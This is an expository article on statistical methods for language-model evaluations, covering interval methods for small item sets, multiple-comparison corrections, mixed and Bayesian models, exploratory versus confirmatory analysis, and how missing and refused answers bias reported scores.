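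Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed. In an example where two models' question scores have a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference with 80% power. The number should be about 727, because the example sets the variance of the differences at 1/9, but the paper's own formula for paired differences gives 1/12. Either way, many specialised benchmarks are too small to distinguish models that are 3 points apart.

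#### Small sets of items

All these intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation fails with fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3, 10, 30 or 100 items with known true scores. The usual 95% interval contained the true score 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer.

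The failure is clearest near the ends of the scale. A model that gets 20 out of 20 items right has a standard error of zero, so its interval runs from 100% to 100%. At 19 out of 20, the interval extends to about 105%. The Wilson interval, an alternative from 1927, gives 84% to 100% for the perfect score. A Bayesian interval that starts by assuming all true scores are equally likely gives nearly the same range. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either, and both take a few lines of code.

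Clustered and paired versions of the usual interval also contained the true value too rarely in small samples, while Bayesian versions did well. This comparison favours the Bayesian methods somewhat, because their starting assumptions match how the true scores were generated in the main simulations. Bowyer and colleagues also tried mismatched assumptions and found that Bayesian coverage was generally still at least as good as the usual method's. They deliberately name no cut-off for what counts as a small sample. For the model in the first section, which got 160 of 200 items right, the Wilson interval is 73.9% to 85.0% and the usual one is 74.5% to 85.5%, so the two methods give nearly the same result.

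#### Comparing many pairs

Eleven models form 55 pairs, and testing each pair at the 0.05 level would produce several false positives even if all the models were equally good. In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) show how to handle this. Their engineering benchmark has 150 templates with 15 problems each, so eleven models gave 24,750 responses. They treated each template as the unit of analysis because its 15 problems come from the same procedure.

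For each pair of models, Gull and colleagues computed the 150 template-level differences and randomly flipped their signs many times to see how often chance would produce an average gap as large as the observed one. They then applied Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of the 55 p-values with 0.05/55, the next with 0.05/54 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. After this correction, 36 of the 55 pairs differed significantly. Among the five best models, which all scored close to the maximum, only three of the ten pairs did. These are strong results about eleven named models, and they required no assumptions about untested models.

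### Fixed or random effects for models

An evaluator who puts all the models into one regression can represent them with fixed or random effects. With *fixed effects*, the regression estimates a separate parameter for each model, without reference to a wider population. With *random effects*, it treats these parameters as draws from a common distribution, usually a bell curve, and estimates that distribution's mean and standard deviation. A regression with both kinds of effect is called a mixed model. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* explains that fixed effects apply only to the groups in the dataset (here, the AI models tested), while random effects also allow predictions for new groups.

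Analyses of named AI models therefore usually treat models as fixed effects and items as random effects. In *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), several language models answered yes/no questions about 200 research papers. The regression used fixed effects for language models and questions, and random effects for papers. The evaluators compared every model with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview using Dunnett's test, which corrects for several comparisons with one baseline. They found no evidence of a difference for four models, but to call those models equally good they would need an interval narrow enough to exclude any difference that matters.

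The random effect also has to be at the right level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that a random effect for a question's category does little to make comparisons between models more precise. Only an effect for the question itself captures the pairing, because it removes the difficulty that both models faced on that question. According to the paper, if the standard error of a difference is close to the unpaired one even though the random effect is sizeable, the regression probably lacks the term that pairs the observations. By that standard, *Beyond State-of-the-Art* might have gained precision from an effect for each question about each paper.

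Random effects for models are tempting because they promise conclusions about models in general. The difficulty is the standard deviation between models. Suppose an evaluator knows every model's true score exactly and finds a standard deviation of 10 points. The 95% interval for the population's standard deviation is then:

| Models | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 5 | 6.0 to 28.7 points |
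| 8 | 6.6 to 20.4 points |
| 22 | 7.7 to 14.3 points |

With five models the upper end is almost five times the lower. In practice the evaluator doesn't know the true scores, so the regression has to subtract the noise in each model's score from the observed spread. If five models answer 100 items each and their true compliance rates are around 30%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the observed spread will be smaller than the expected noise in about 41% of evaluations. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the regression proceeds as if the models were identical.

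The ecology guide says a reasonable estimate needs at least five groups and warns of this collapse with fewer. Software often flags such a result as a "singular fit". *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), a study of translation, tried two regressions that let each language model respond differently to features such as context. Both gave singular fits, so the paper reports a simpler regression in which models differ only in their overall level. It also includes the diagnostics for the failed regressions, which is good practice, but the simpler regression has the weakness described above for *AMEL*.

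Ecologists still debate how to analyze data with few groups, as Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022) note in *Fixed or random?*. Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, found in simulations that having few groups had little influence on estimates of the fixed effects, which are often what the researcher cares about. This is somewhat reassuring for an evaluator who has few groups, such as models, and wants the average effect of a prompt, provided the effect is about the same in every model. An evaluation with few models has little power to check that.

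Resampling whole groups does not solve the problem either. Qiu drew samples of 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, and built intervals by resampling repositories. These intervals contained the true score 91% of the time with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one. Widening the ordinary interval using a ρ taken from ten earlier submissions raised coverage to 94–95%. Similarly, an evaluator with six models could use the spread between models on a larger leaderboard, if that leaderboard's models and task resemble the new ones.

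### Statistical models in the NIST report

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), is the full report for the NIST summary in the first section. It evaluates 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (many kinds of reasoning task) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual knowledge questions).

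NIST compared simpler methods with a generalized linear mixed model, or GLMM. The most basic GLMM for right-or-wrong answers adds each language model's ability to each question's easiness to get the log-odds of a correct answer. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, so log-odds of 0 correspond to a 50% chance of a correct answer and log-odds of 1 to about 73%. NIST treats question easiness as a random effect, which suits generalized accuracy, a language model's performance on the wider set of similar questions.

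For benchmark accuracy, the common method of dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √n gave intervals that were too wide, because it counts the choice of questions as a source of uncertainty even though the questions are fixed. For generalized accuracy, the same method was valid but imprecise. Averaging several answers per question narrowed the intervals, and the GLMM narrowed them further while giving similar estimates. This extra precision depends on further assumptions about the data, which the evaluator can partly check.

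The GLMM also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables of penguins and the other testing logical validity. On the penguin task, the models were more consistent when answering the same question repeatedly, but their performance varied more between questions. Adding questions would steady the penguin score most, while collecting repeated answers to each question would help relatively more on the logic task.

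Neither of NIST's measures extends the result to new models. If the twenty-two models were a reasonable sample, they would support a rough estimate of the spread between models, but Keller and colleagues chose to answer an easier question.

### Partial pooling and the prior in HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The framework represents evaluation data as a hierarchy, with repeats within items, items within subdomains such as a particular coding benchmark, and subdomains within domains such as coding. Language models form a further level.

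Its central technique is partial pooling. An evaluator could estimate each model's score from that model's answers alone (no pooling) or give all models one common score (complete pooling). Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two. In a simple version, the weight on a model's own score is

τ² / (τ² + s²),

where τ is the standard deviation between models and s is the standard error of the model's own score. Suppose a model complies with 40% of 20 requests and the panel average is 30%. The standard error is about 10 points. If τ is also 10 points, the weight is about one half and the estimate moves to 35%. With 400 requests the weight rises to 0.95 and the estimate is 39.5%. Noisy scores move a lot towards the average and precise ones barely move, which protects the evaluator from overreading an extreme result on a small task.

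Random effects can be worthwhile even with a small panel of models. *DEPART* (2026) compared 7 models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages, which creates hundreds of combinations with little data in each. It used random effects because separate fixed parameters would have been unstable. The goal was to get steadier estimates for the combinations tested, and having only seven models does not in itself prevent that.

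But the amount of pooling depends on τ, and with few models the data contain little information about it. A Bayesian analysis supplies the missing information through the *prior*, a distribution that describes which values of τ the evaluator considers plausible before seeing the data. In one example, Luettgau and colleagues compare two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a prior that puts 95% of its weight on a τ below 0.2 in log-odds, which is about 5 points near a score of 50%. In another example, with four models, 95% of the prior lies below about 1.0, or 23 points.

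As a simplified example of how much this matters, suppose the evaluator knows every model's log-odds exactly, as if from unlimited items, and the log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.71. The table gives the most probable τ under each prior.

| Models | Prior from the two-model example | Prior from the four-model example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
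| 22 | 0.49 | 0.68 |

With two models, changing the prior almost doubles the estimate. With 22 models, the tighter prior still pulls the estimate well below 0.71, but the gap is smaller. Collecting more answers from the same models would not change any of these figures.

Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, showed that a popular family of supposedly neutral priors causes serious problems, and suggested the half-t prior for small numbers of groups. A later post on Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), favours a half-normal prior with a scale of 1, wider than either of those above. An evaluator should therefore report the prior and show the result under at least one other. Luettgau and colleagues also recommend prior predictive checks, which simulate scores from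 the priors before any fitting to see whether the scores look plausible.

The prior matters much less for results about named models with many answers. The two-model example used a tight prior but still showed a clear gap on DS-1000, a coding benchmark with 1,000 items, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 34% to 40% and GPT-4o at 47% to 53%. Luettgau and colleagues write that the framework suits "low-data scenarios", by which they mean fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, not few models.

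Their rule for comparing two models is less convincing. They call the models different if the two intervals do not overlap, equivalent if one lies inside the other, and the result inconclusive otherwise. Models A and B above, with 80% and 75% on 400 items, have overlapping intervals although the paired difference is clear. A model with very few answers has such a wide interval that it may contain almost any other model's interval, but this does not show that the two are equivalent. An interval for the difference avoids both problems.

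Larger datasets make random effects for models more credible. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fitted a Bayesian mixed model with partial pooling to 29,923 results from 54 models on 9 benchmarks. Fifty-four models are enough to estimate the spread between models fairly well, but with only nine benchmarks, the spread between benchmarks is almost as uncertain as in the small panels discussed here.

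### Two levels of claim

An evaluator with a small panel can make firm claims about each model and exploratory claims across models, and keep the two separate in the text. The evidence for the firm claims comes from the items, as in "Model A scored 5 points higher than Model B (95% interval 1.2 to 8.8, paired over 400 items)." If there are several such comparisons, the evaluator adds a correction like Holm's. The firm claims still depend on the prompt and the scoring method, but not on how the evaluator chose the panel.

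In the second kind, each model counts once. For the eight models at the start of this section, the evaluator could write that the four open-weight models complied with requests 12 percentage points more often on average, with an interval of −5 to 29 based on eight models. The eight individual rates belong beside that sentence because they may show that one unusual model produces most of the gap. *AMEL* states the limits of its results well, reporting that the pattern held across 12 models from 5 providers and adding, "I cannot extrapolate to model families I did not test."

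Publishing each model's result with its own standard error also lets other evaluators combine it with results from models they have tested on the same items, so the number of models can grow without one team having to run them all.

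## What does it mean to call a test exploratory?

Careful evaluators would call the 12-point gap between open-weight and closed models (interval −5 to 29) exploratory. An exploratory analysis suggests a hypothesis but cannot also test it. In a confirmatory analysis, the evaluator fixes the hypothesis, the data and the method before seeing any results.

The statistician John Tukey popularized the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory analysis in *Exploratory Data Analysis* (1977), where he compared exploration to detective work and confirmation to a trial. He wanted statisticians to explore more, but later writers have mostly worried that researchers present exploratory findings as if they were confirmed. In *An agenda for purely confirmatory research* (2012), Wagenmakers and colleagues observed that psychologists almost never commit to a method of analysis before they see the data,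 which tempts them to adjust the method until it gives the result they hoped for.

The usual remedy is preregistration, which means publicly archiving the plans for the experiment and analysis before starting. The Bayesian Spectacles blog post *Don't Interfere with my Art* distinguishes this from a Registered Report, a type of article whose methods a journal reviews and accepts before data collection. Any evaluator can preregister, because it doesn't require a journal.

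### Choices that leave no trace

In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn simulated how flexible analysis affects the rate of false positives. They tested four common kinds of flexibility, such as choosing between two outcome measures or adding participants after a first look at the data. Using all four raised the rate from 5% to about 61%.

A p-value can be too low even when a researcher runs only one test. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) distinguish "fishing", in which a researcher runs many tests and reports the best, from a less visible procedure, in which the researcher runs one reasonable test but would have run a different, equally reasonable one if the data had come out differently. The p-value is still too low in the second case because it is calculated as if the researcher would have run the same test on any data.

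With eight models, one choice made after seeing the scores can push the false positive rate above 5%. Suppose three models are clearly open-weight, four are closed, and the developer of the eighth lets only approved researchers download its weights. With groups this small, a rank test is significant at the 5% level only if the two groups' scores do not overlap. If openness makes no difference, this happens 2.9% of the time when the eighth model is counted as open (four against four) and 3.6% of the time when it is counted as closed (three against five). An evaluator who looks at the scores and picks whichever classification separates the groups will get a significant result 5.7% of the time. Either classification is defensible, and the evaluator may sincerely believe they ran only one test. Other choices, such as which judge to use or whether to drop a model that often refused to answer,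 raise the rate further.

Gelman and Loken add that such flexibility does the most damage when effects and samples are small and measurements are noisy. Most comparisons across a few models fit this description.

### Two reasons for the label

Evaluators call a test "exploratory" for two different reasons. The hypothesis may have come from the data, so the same data cannot test it, or the sample may be too small to test the hypothesis, wherever it came from. These problems often occur together, but preregistration solves only the first.

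Suppose an evaluator preregisters a test of whether larger models comply with more harmful requests, names eight models, and follows the plan exactly. The test is confirmatory, but if the true correlation is 0.4, it has only about a 16% chance of producing a significant result, as calculated earlier. If the evaluator initially thought a correlation of that size was as likely as none at all, a non-significant result lowers the probability of the correlation from 50% to 47%, so the evaluator learns almost nothing. With 80% power, the same result would lower it to 17%.

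A test can be exploratory even when the sample is large. Suppose an evaluator reads through one model's answers to 4,000 questions and notices that it does badly on questions containing dates. Testing that hypothesis on the same answers would be exploratory, because the hypothesis came from them. With this many questions, the evaluator can easily avoid the problem by exploring half of them and keeping the other half for the test. Splitting eight models the same way would leave only four, which is too few for a useful test.

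The word "exploratory" alone doesn't show whether a pattern was noticed after the fact or a planned test had little power. Readers can tell what kind of new evidence would help from a slightly longer description, such as "We noticed this pattern after seeing the scores" or "We planned this test, but eight models give it little power."

### Correcting for many tests

If an evaluator runs ten independent tests at the 0.05 level and none of the effects exists, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Comparing every pair of eight models already takes 28 tests, which would raise the chance to 76% if the tests were independent. They are not, because each model appears in seven pairs. If the eight models are equally good and their scores are independent and equally precise, the chance of at least one significant difference is about 51%.

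The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests and a threshold of 0.05, a p-value must be at or below 0.005 to count as significant. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, however the tests are related. It also makes real effects harder to detect.

Holm's correction, which the engineering benchmark above used for its 55 pairs, gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never yields fewer significant results. Suppose four tests give p-values of 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.040. Bonferroni compares each with 0.0125, so only the first is significant. Holm compares them in order with 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so all four are significant.

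Evaluators can also report adjusted p-values. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) tested whether four differences in how prompts reach a coding model change the share of tasks it solves. The smallest of the four p-values was 0.11. Holm's method multiplies it by the number of tests, which gives an adjusted p-value of 0.44.

Neither correction allows many tests in a small panel. With four models against four, the smallest attainable p-value is 0.029, but running two tests lowers the threshold to 0.025, so neither test can reach significance. This is true of Holm as well as Bonferroni, because their first steps are the same. Five models against five allow at most six tests, and six against six allow at most 23.

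Some statisticians prefer to avoid corrections for multiple comparisons. Gelman's *In one of life's horrible ironies, I wrote a paper* (2014) discusses the forking-paths article alongside an earlier one, *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, which he wrote with Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima. The earlier article relies on partial pooling, which makes false alarms rarer. With eight models, though, partial pooling depends on a prior that is open to debate, as the correction was.

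### Two papers from 2026

In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) ran 18 significance tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. Three small open-weight models repeatedly used a software tool that occasionally failed, and Mao varied how often it failed. Mao hypothesized that a model's explanation of a failure would get longer as failures became rarer, then shorter once they were very rare.

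Mao argues that applying a correction "mechanically" would not make the paper more honest, since each result already comes with an effect size and a standard error, and Mao asks readers to treat every p-value as exploratory. The argument has some merit because a correction needs a known number of tests, and 18 is too low a count if the data guided some of the choices. A corrected p-value would then look more trustworthy than it is.

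But the correction would have given readers useful information with no downside. If none of the effects existed and the tests were independent, 18 tests would produce at least one false positive 60% of the time. Two of Mao's findings look solid before correction. Under Holm's method, the finding that models' stated confidence varied less when they explained failures in batches (p < 0.0001) is still significant, but the finding that they reported 27 points less confidence when told directly about a failure (p = 0.0060) is not.

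Even the surviving result is weak evidence about models in general. The test treats 420 separate failures and batch explanations as independent observations, but they come from three models, and only two of the three became steadier. Correcting for the number of tests does not fix this error in the sample size.

Mao also added 90 trials after one pair of tests gave borderline p-values of 0.061 and 0.122, and describes this decision as data-dependent. With the larger dataset, the p-values rose to 0.375 and 0.584. A separate result had looked strong, with a difference of 5.2 words in explanation length and a p-value of 0.0095, but the extra trials reduced the difference to 3.7 words and raised the p-value to 0.109. Mao reports this change, which shows how an uncorrected p-value below 0.01 can rise above 0.1 with more data.

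Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, kept planned and unplanned tests apart. They trained small neural networks on biological data and asked which network would do best on data unlike its training data. The usual method picks the network with the lowest error on a validation set. They tested whether a measure of activity inside the network, which they call the proxy, could outperform or improve that method. Their record-keeping would suit any evaluation, though the paper is not about language models.

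Before the first confirmatory run, they saved the final plan in a file and attached the file's hash to every row of results. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. A matching hash proves that the plan stayed the same, but not when they wrote it. Publishing the plan or its hash in advance is stronger evidence that the plan came first.

They then listed every departure from the plan. In one of four planned conditions, the proxy beat the usual method in all 20 repetitions, with a corrected p-value below 0.001. The proxy had mostly picked networks whose predictions hardly varied, which happened to give low error on that dataset. Excluding networks that had largely stopped working raised the p-value to 0.108. Because they devised the exclusion rule after seeing the result, they kept the original analysis as primary and reported the other beside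 it. They labeled the analyses added after they saw the results as exploratory and "never pooled with confirmatory tests".

Their appendix also shows why the plan should specify the family, the set of tests that a correction covers. An evaluator who chooses the family after seeing the p-values can often choose one that gives the conclusion they want. Adding the proxy to the usual method significantly improved the choice of network in three of the four planned conditions, with corrected p-values between 0.027 and 0.047. When the researchers included a fifth, similar condition that they had left out, only one of the three improvements remained significant.

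Unlike evaluators of commercial models, Nagarsekar and colleagues could train new networks whenever they needed more observations, and they ran 20 or 30 repetitions per condition. But separating exploratory from confirmatory tests takes only some care, and a team with eight models can do it just as well.

### What the label commits an author to

An author who calls a test exploratory should list every test they ran on the question, including those that showed nothing. A p-value of 0.03 is weaker evidence if it was the lowest of 28 than if it came from the only test. If the author has lost count, they should say so and describe the kinds of comparison they tried.

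Each result also needs an effect size and an interval, so that readers can judge whether the effect would matter if it were real. Reporting only the intervals that exclude zero exaggerates effects, just as reporting only significant p-values does, which is another reason to list every result.

An exploratory result should stay out of the title, the abstract's main finding and any press release. It can still appear elsewhere in the abstract if the wording makes clear that it is exploratory. For example, "In one of 14 unplanned comparisons, open-weight models complied more often" is acceptable, but "Open-weight models are less safe" is not.

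Finally, the author should describe the new data that would test the hypothesis, because "more research is needed" is too vague. A useful description gives the direction of the expected effect, the smallest effect that would matter, the items and scoring rule, and which models would count.

### Testing the hypothesis on later models

Nguyen shows how much results can change between exploring and testing. In each of three attempts to improve an agent built on Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, Nguyen ran several variants on 48 programming tasks and picked the one that solved the most. Nguyen then compared that variant with the unchanged agent once, on new tasks, under a rule fixed in advance.

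| Attempt | Lead on the first tasks | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6.2 points | −0.35 points |
| 2 | +1.0 points | −0.39 points |
| 3 | +5.2 points | +4.10 points |

The leads were partly due to selection. Nguyen estimates that the best of five variants would lead by 2.4 points on average even if none differed from the original agent. The third variant kept most of its lead, but its p-value of 0.0405 was above the required threshold of 0.025. Nguyen calls all three "not confirmed" and warns against reading this as "no effect", since the third test had only about an even chance of detecting a real gain of the required size.

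Nguyen needed new tasks because the claim was about one agent. For a claim about models in general, the evaluator needs new models, which developers release all the time. The evaluator can publish the hypothesis, the analysis and a rule for which future models to include, then wait for those models to be released. Without the rule, the results could influence which models the evaluator includes. Preregistration usually leaves some doubt about whether the researcher had already seen the data, but a plan dated before a model's release removes that doubt unless the evaluator had early access to the model.

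A new test of a pattern must exclude the models that suggested it. Suppose an evaluator notices that four open-weight models all scored above four closed ones, then adds one new model to each group. Even if openness makes no difference, a rank test on all ten models will be significant 49% of the time, because the eight original models already fit the pattern.

A proper test may take a while because it needs new models. If the true gap is 12 points and the standard deviation within each group is 10, the test needs about 12 new models per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If the true gap is 6 points, it needs about 45 per group. The larger number is often the safer guide, because the first estimate of an effect noticed in the data is usually too high.

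Later models are also imperfect substitutes for the original ones. Developers may have changed their safety training, perhaps in response to the first report, and published test items can end up in training data. If next year's models don't show the gap, it may have been a coincidence, or it may have been real and since closed. Testing some of the original models on new items helps, because if a model's score holds up, it wasn't due to luck with the first items.

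### Is the label only a disclaimer?

Critics have reason to distrust the word "exploratory". Discover's *p values and exploratory research* objects that if the label depends on the researcher's intentions, the same analysis of the same data could be exploratory for one researcher and confirmatory for another. It considers a stricter rule, "no preregistration, no p-values", under which unplanned analyses would use only descriptive statistics.

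A dated plan resolves the first objection because readers can check it without knowing anyone's intentions. The stricter rule has some appeal for small panels, where an across-model p-value adds little to a list of eight scores. But it would remove p-values that help readers dismiss a pattern, such as the one from Mao's test of the curve in explanation length. It also wouldn't prevent overstatement, since authors can overstate an average as easily as a p-value.

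Mao's paper shows how the label can fail. In the limitations section, Mao tells readers to treat every p-value as exploratory. Yet in the abstract, Mao describes the predicted rise in explanation length as "present and confirmed", though only in the condition where models had to explain each failure immediately. Mao turned to that condition, one of five, after the combined data had seemed to contradict the hypothesis. A regression on 210 individual failures then found no evidence of the predicted curve (p = 0.814) and explained less than 1% of the variation in length. Mao reports this in the body of the paper, but many readers will see only the abstract.

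The abstract could have said that explanations were longest on average at a 5% failure rate in one of five conditions, and that a regression could not distinguish this pattern from noise.

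## How should missing and N/A answers be reported?

An evaluator who writes a plan in advance also has to decide how to handle N/A answers, which are responses that yield no usable score. For example, a model may refuse a question, or the program that reads its responses may fail to find an answer. The N/A rate is the share of planned responses that yield no usable score. It belongs in the report for each model and each condition, because an average over the panel can hide one model with a very high rate.

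In a small panel, one model with many N/A answers can change a group's average a lot. Suppose one of the four closed models in the earlier example has an N/A rate of 20%. Counting those answers as compliance instead of non-compliance raises that model's rate by 20 points and the group's average by 5, which is almost half of the 12-point gap between open-weight and closed models.

### Where N/A answers come from

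| Cause | What happens | What it usually reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer, or a safety filter blocks it | The model as its provider sells it |
| Unreadable format | The program that extracts answers (the parser) finds none | The model, the parser, or both |
| Truncation | The answer hits a length limit | The model's wordiness and the evaluator's limit |
| Failed call | The network fails, the server times out, or the budget runs out | The apparatus |
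| Item that does not apply | The question refers to a missing image, for example | The item |
| Judge's N/A | The judge declines to score or returns "not applicable" | The judge, or the scoring rules |

Sorting answers by cause takes care, because one cause can look like another. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judge models and recorded refusals separately from unreadable answers. Each provider flags refusals with its own code, so a program that recognises only one provider's code would report no refusals for the others.

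In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) list two unanswered questions as refusals, although both came back as server errors. They gave 1,273 medical exam questions to 28 model configurations, some of them "decision models", which pick one of several given options instead of writing text. One decision model, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, failed on the same two questions in all three runs, which would be unlikely if the cause were a network problem.

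Unreadable answers are the hardest to attribute to either the model or the parser. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often a simple text search failed to find an answer in models' responses. On one set of science questions, it failed for 97.6% of responses from the smallest EuroLLM model and 0.0% from the next size up. The rate also depends on the task. For a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, it was 5.2% on an easy benchmark and 47.4% on a harder one. If a person can find the answer in the text, the miss is a parser error in a test of the model's knowledge, but a model error if other software has to use the output.

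A model's settings can also produce N/A answers. In *ManagerBench* (2025), models had to choose between options A and B. A version of Gemini with bounded thinking gave neither letter in 44.51% of its responses, compared with 0.20% for ordinary Gemini. Someone who saw only the first figure might conclude that Gemini avoids difficult choices.

A judge's "not applicable" verdicts can hide how the tested model behaves. Suppose a judge checks whether each answer cites its sources accurately and returns "not applicable" when there are no citations. A model that rarely cites anything will be scored on only a few answers. The evaluator should report how often the model cited sources and how accurately it cited them.

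#### A parser that lost most of the data

Technical faults can remove far more data than refusals. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked GPT-5 to estimate how people in 90 societies would rate 150 everyday scenarios, such as arguing at a party. GPT-5 refused in only 195 of 82,935 calls (0.24%), and another 84 calls returned nothing. But because of a parsing fault, the main dataset had ratings for only 15.6% of its 67,340 calls, even though the complete replies were on file.

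Eriksson and colleagues preregistered two hypotheses based on the incomplete data before they corrected it. The correction raised the average correlation between GPT-5's estimates and survey results from 0.209 to 0.27. It also lowered the estimated differences between societies from 58% to 49% of their size in the survey.

Noise from missing answers may explain these shifts. The study averaged up to five answers for each society and scenario, and an average of fewer answers is noisier. Noise weakens correlations and exaggerates differences, so the faulty figures would have shifted in the observed directions even if the parser had dropped answers at random. Data from three other models, which the fault did not affect, supported both hypotheses. Comparing the number of stored ratings with the number planned would have exposed the problem immediately.

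### When missing answers bias the result

Suppose a model responds to 400 harmful requests and a judge model decides whether each response complied. The judge returns no score for 80 responses. Of the 320 it scores, 32 (10%) complied. Whether 10% is a good estimate for all 400 depends on why the other 80 have no score. Statisticians distinguish three cases, using terms that date back to Donald Rubin's 1976 work.

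Scores are *missing completely at random* if every response had the same chance of going unscored, as in a brief network outage. The 320 scored responses are then a random sample of the 400, and the estimate of 10% is unbiased, though less precise than an estimate from all 400.

Scores are *missing at random* if the chance that a score is missing depends only on things the evaluator has recorded, such as the topic. Suppose half the requests concern fraud and half concern weapons. The judge scored all 200 fraud responses, of which 10 complied (5%), but only 120 weapons responses, of which 22 complied (18.3%). If the judge declined to score weapons responses regardless of whether they complied, the evaluator can average the rates for the two topics to estimate an overall compliance rate of 11.7%.

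Scores are *missing not at random* if the chance that a score is missing depends on the score itself, even after accounting for everything recorded. For example, the judge might decline to score a response because it contains the detailed instructions that make it compliant. Suppose 80 of 400 responses complied, and the judge declined to score 48 of those and 32 of the other 320. Of the 320 responses it scored, 32 would be compliant, so the reported rate would be 10% when the true rate was 20%.

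An evaluator can't tell from the scores alone which case applies, because the cases differ in the missing scores. If the response text exists, a person can score the N/A answers or a random sample of them, though a refusal usually contains nothing to score.

Refusals are the main reason to suspect that answers are missing not at random. A model asked about chemistry may refuse the dangerous questions and answer the harmless ones. Its accuracy on the questions it answered then gives little idea of what it knows about the rest.

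Bellibatlu and colleagues asked judges which of two passages was more relevant to a query about COVID-19 research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 249 of 1,000 calls, Claude Opus 4.7 refused about 5%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. The prompts were identical, so the difference comes from the judges' safety behaviour. Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that the missing verdicts are "not missing at random", which is plausible for medical material, although the refusal rates alone can't prove it.

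Sonnet also gave 168 unreadable answers. An evaluator who combined them with the refusals would report that Sonnet broke the required format 41.7% of the time. Among the 751 calls it did not refuse, it broke the format 22.4% of the time.

N/A answers are especially hard to handle when comparing two conditions, because the condition can change the N/A rate. In the same test, Sonnet's rate of unreadable answers was 32.7% under one set of wordings and 12.2% under the other. So part of the apparent effect of wording on Sonnet's verdicts was an effect on whether the parser could read them. Restricting the comparison to items answered under both wordings does not fully solve this, because it removes the items where the wording determined whether the judge answered.

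### What question does each treatment answer?

The table applies the common treatments to the 400 responses above.

| Treatment of N/A answers | Question it answers | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | How often did the model comply when the judge gave a score? | 10% |
| Count them as non-compliance | What share of all responses did the judge find compliant? | 8% |
| Count them as compliance | What share of all responses did the judge fail to clear? | 28% |
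| Retry | What is the rate after further attempts to get a score? | Depends on the new scores |
| Impute (fill in) by topic | What if N/A responses resemble scored ones on the same topic? | 11.7% |
| Keep only items that every model answered | How do the models compare on their shared items? | Depends on the panel |

Excluding N/A answers makes sense when they come from failed calls. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, excludes calls that return nothing and reports them under a separate heading. It also excludes answers the parser cannot read, but reports how the results would change if those were scored as wrong. Excluding refusals is harder to defend, because refusing difficult questions could then raise a model's score.

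#### Scoring as wrong or right

Scoring N/A answers as wrong suits a user who needs an answer and doesn't care why it's missing. *JMed48k* (2026), which uses Japanese medical licensing exams, scores refusals, unreadable answers and missing results as incorrect so that every model's score has the same denominator.

When failed responses are scored as zero, a low score no longer shows what went wrong. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, scored them this way in a run with 2,131 question variants per model. One Ministral model failed on 757 variants, or 36%, which lowered its average regardless of the quality of its other answers. Claude Fable 5 failed on 47, all because of content filtering. Those zeros are fair if the score describes the product, but they are not evidence of poor literary analysis. The paper reports the number of failures for each model,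 so readers can see how many zeros came from failed responses.

Sometimes a refusal is the correct answer. *JMed48k* removes the images from some questions, and models in the GPT-5 family occasionally respond that the figure is missing. The benchmark scores this as incorrect, although a doctor might well give the same response. *RefusalBench* (2025) includes deliberately unanswerable questions and credits a refusal if the model also identifies the right kind of problem. Likewise, when a test measures compliance with harmful requests, the tested model's refusal is a valid result and should not count as N/A.

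#### Retrying

Freyer and colleagues allowed up to ten retries after an unusable answer, stopping at the first readable answer even if it was wrong. Retries produced readable answers for 225 of the 240 initial failures. They counted the other 15 (12 truncated answers and three refusals) as wrong.

Retries mattered most for GLM-5. Its accuracy was 89.71% when first-attempt failures counted as wrong and 94.97% with retries. The decision model JEV scored 88.30% either way, so GLM-5's lead over JEV grew from 1.4 to 6.7 points. The 6.7-point lead is the better guide only for someone whose software can retry.

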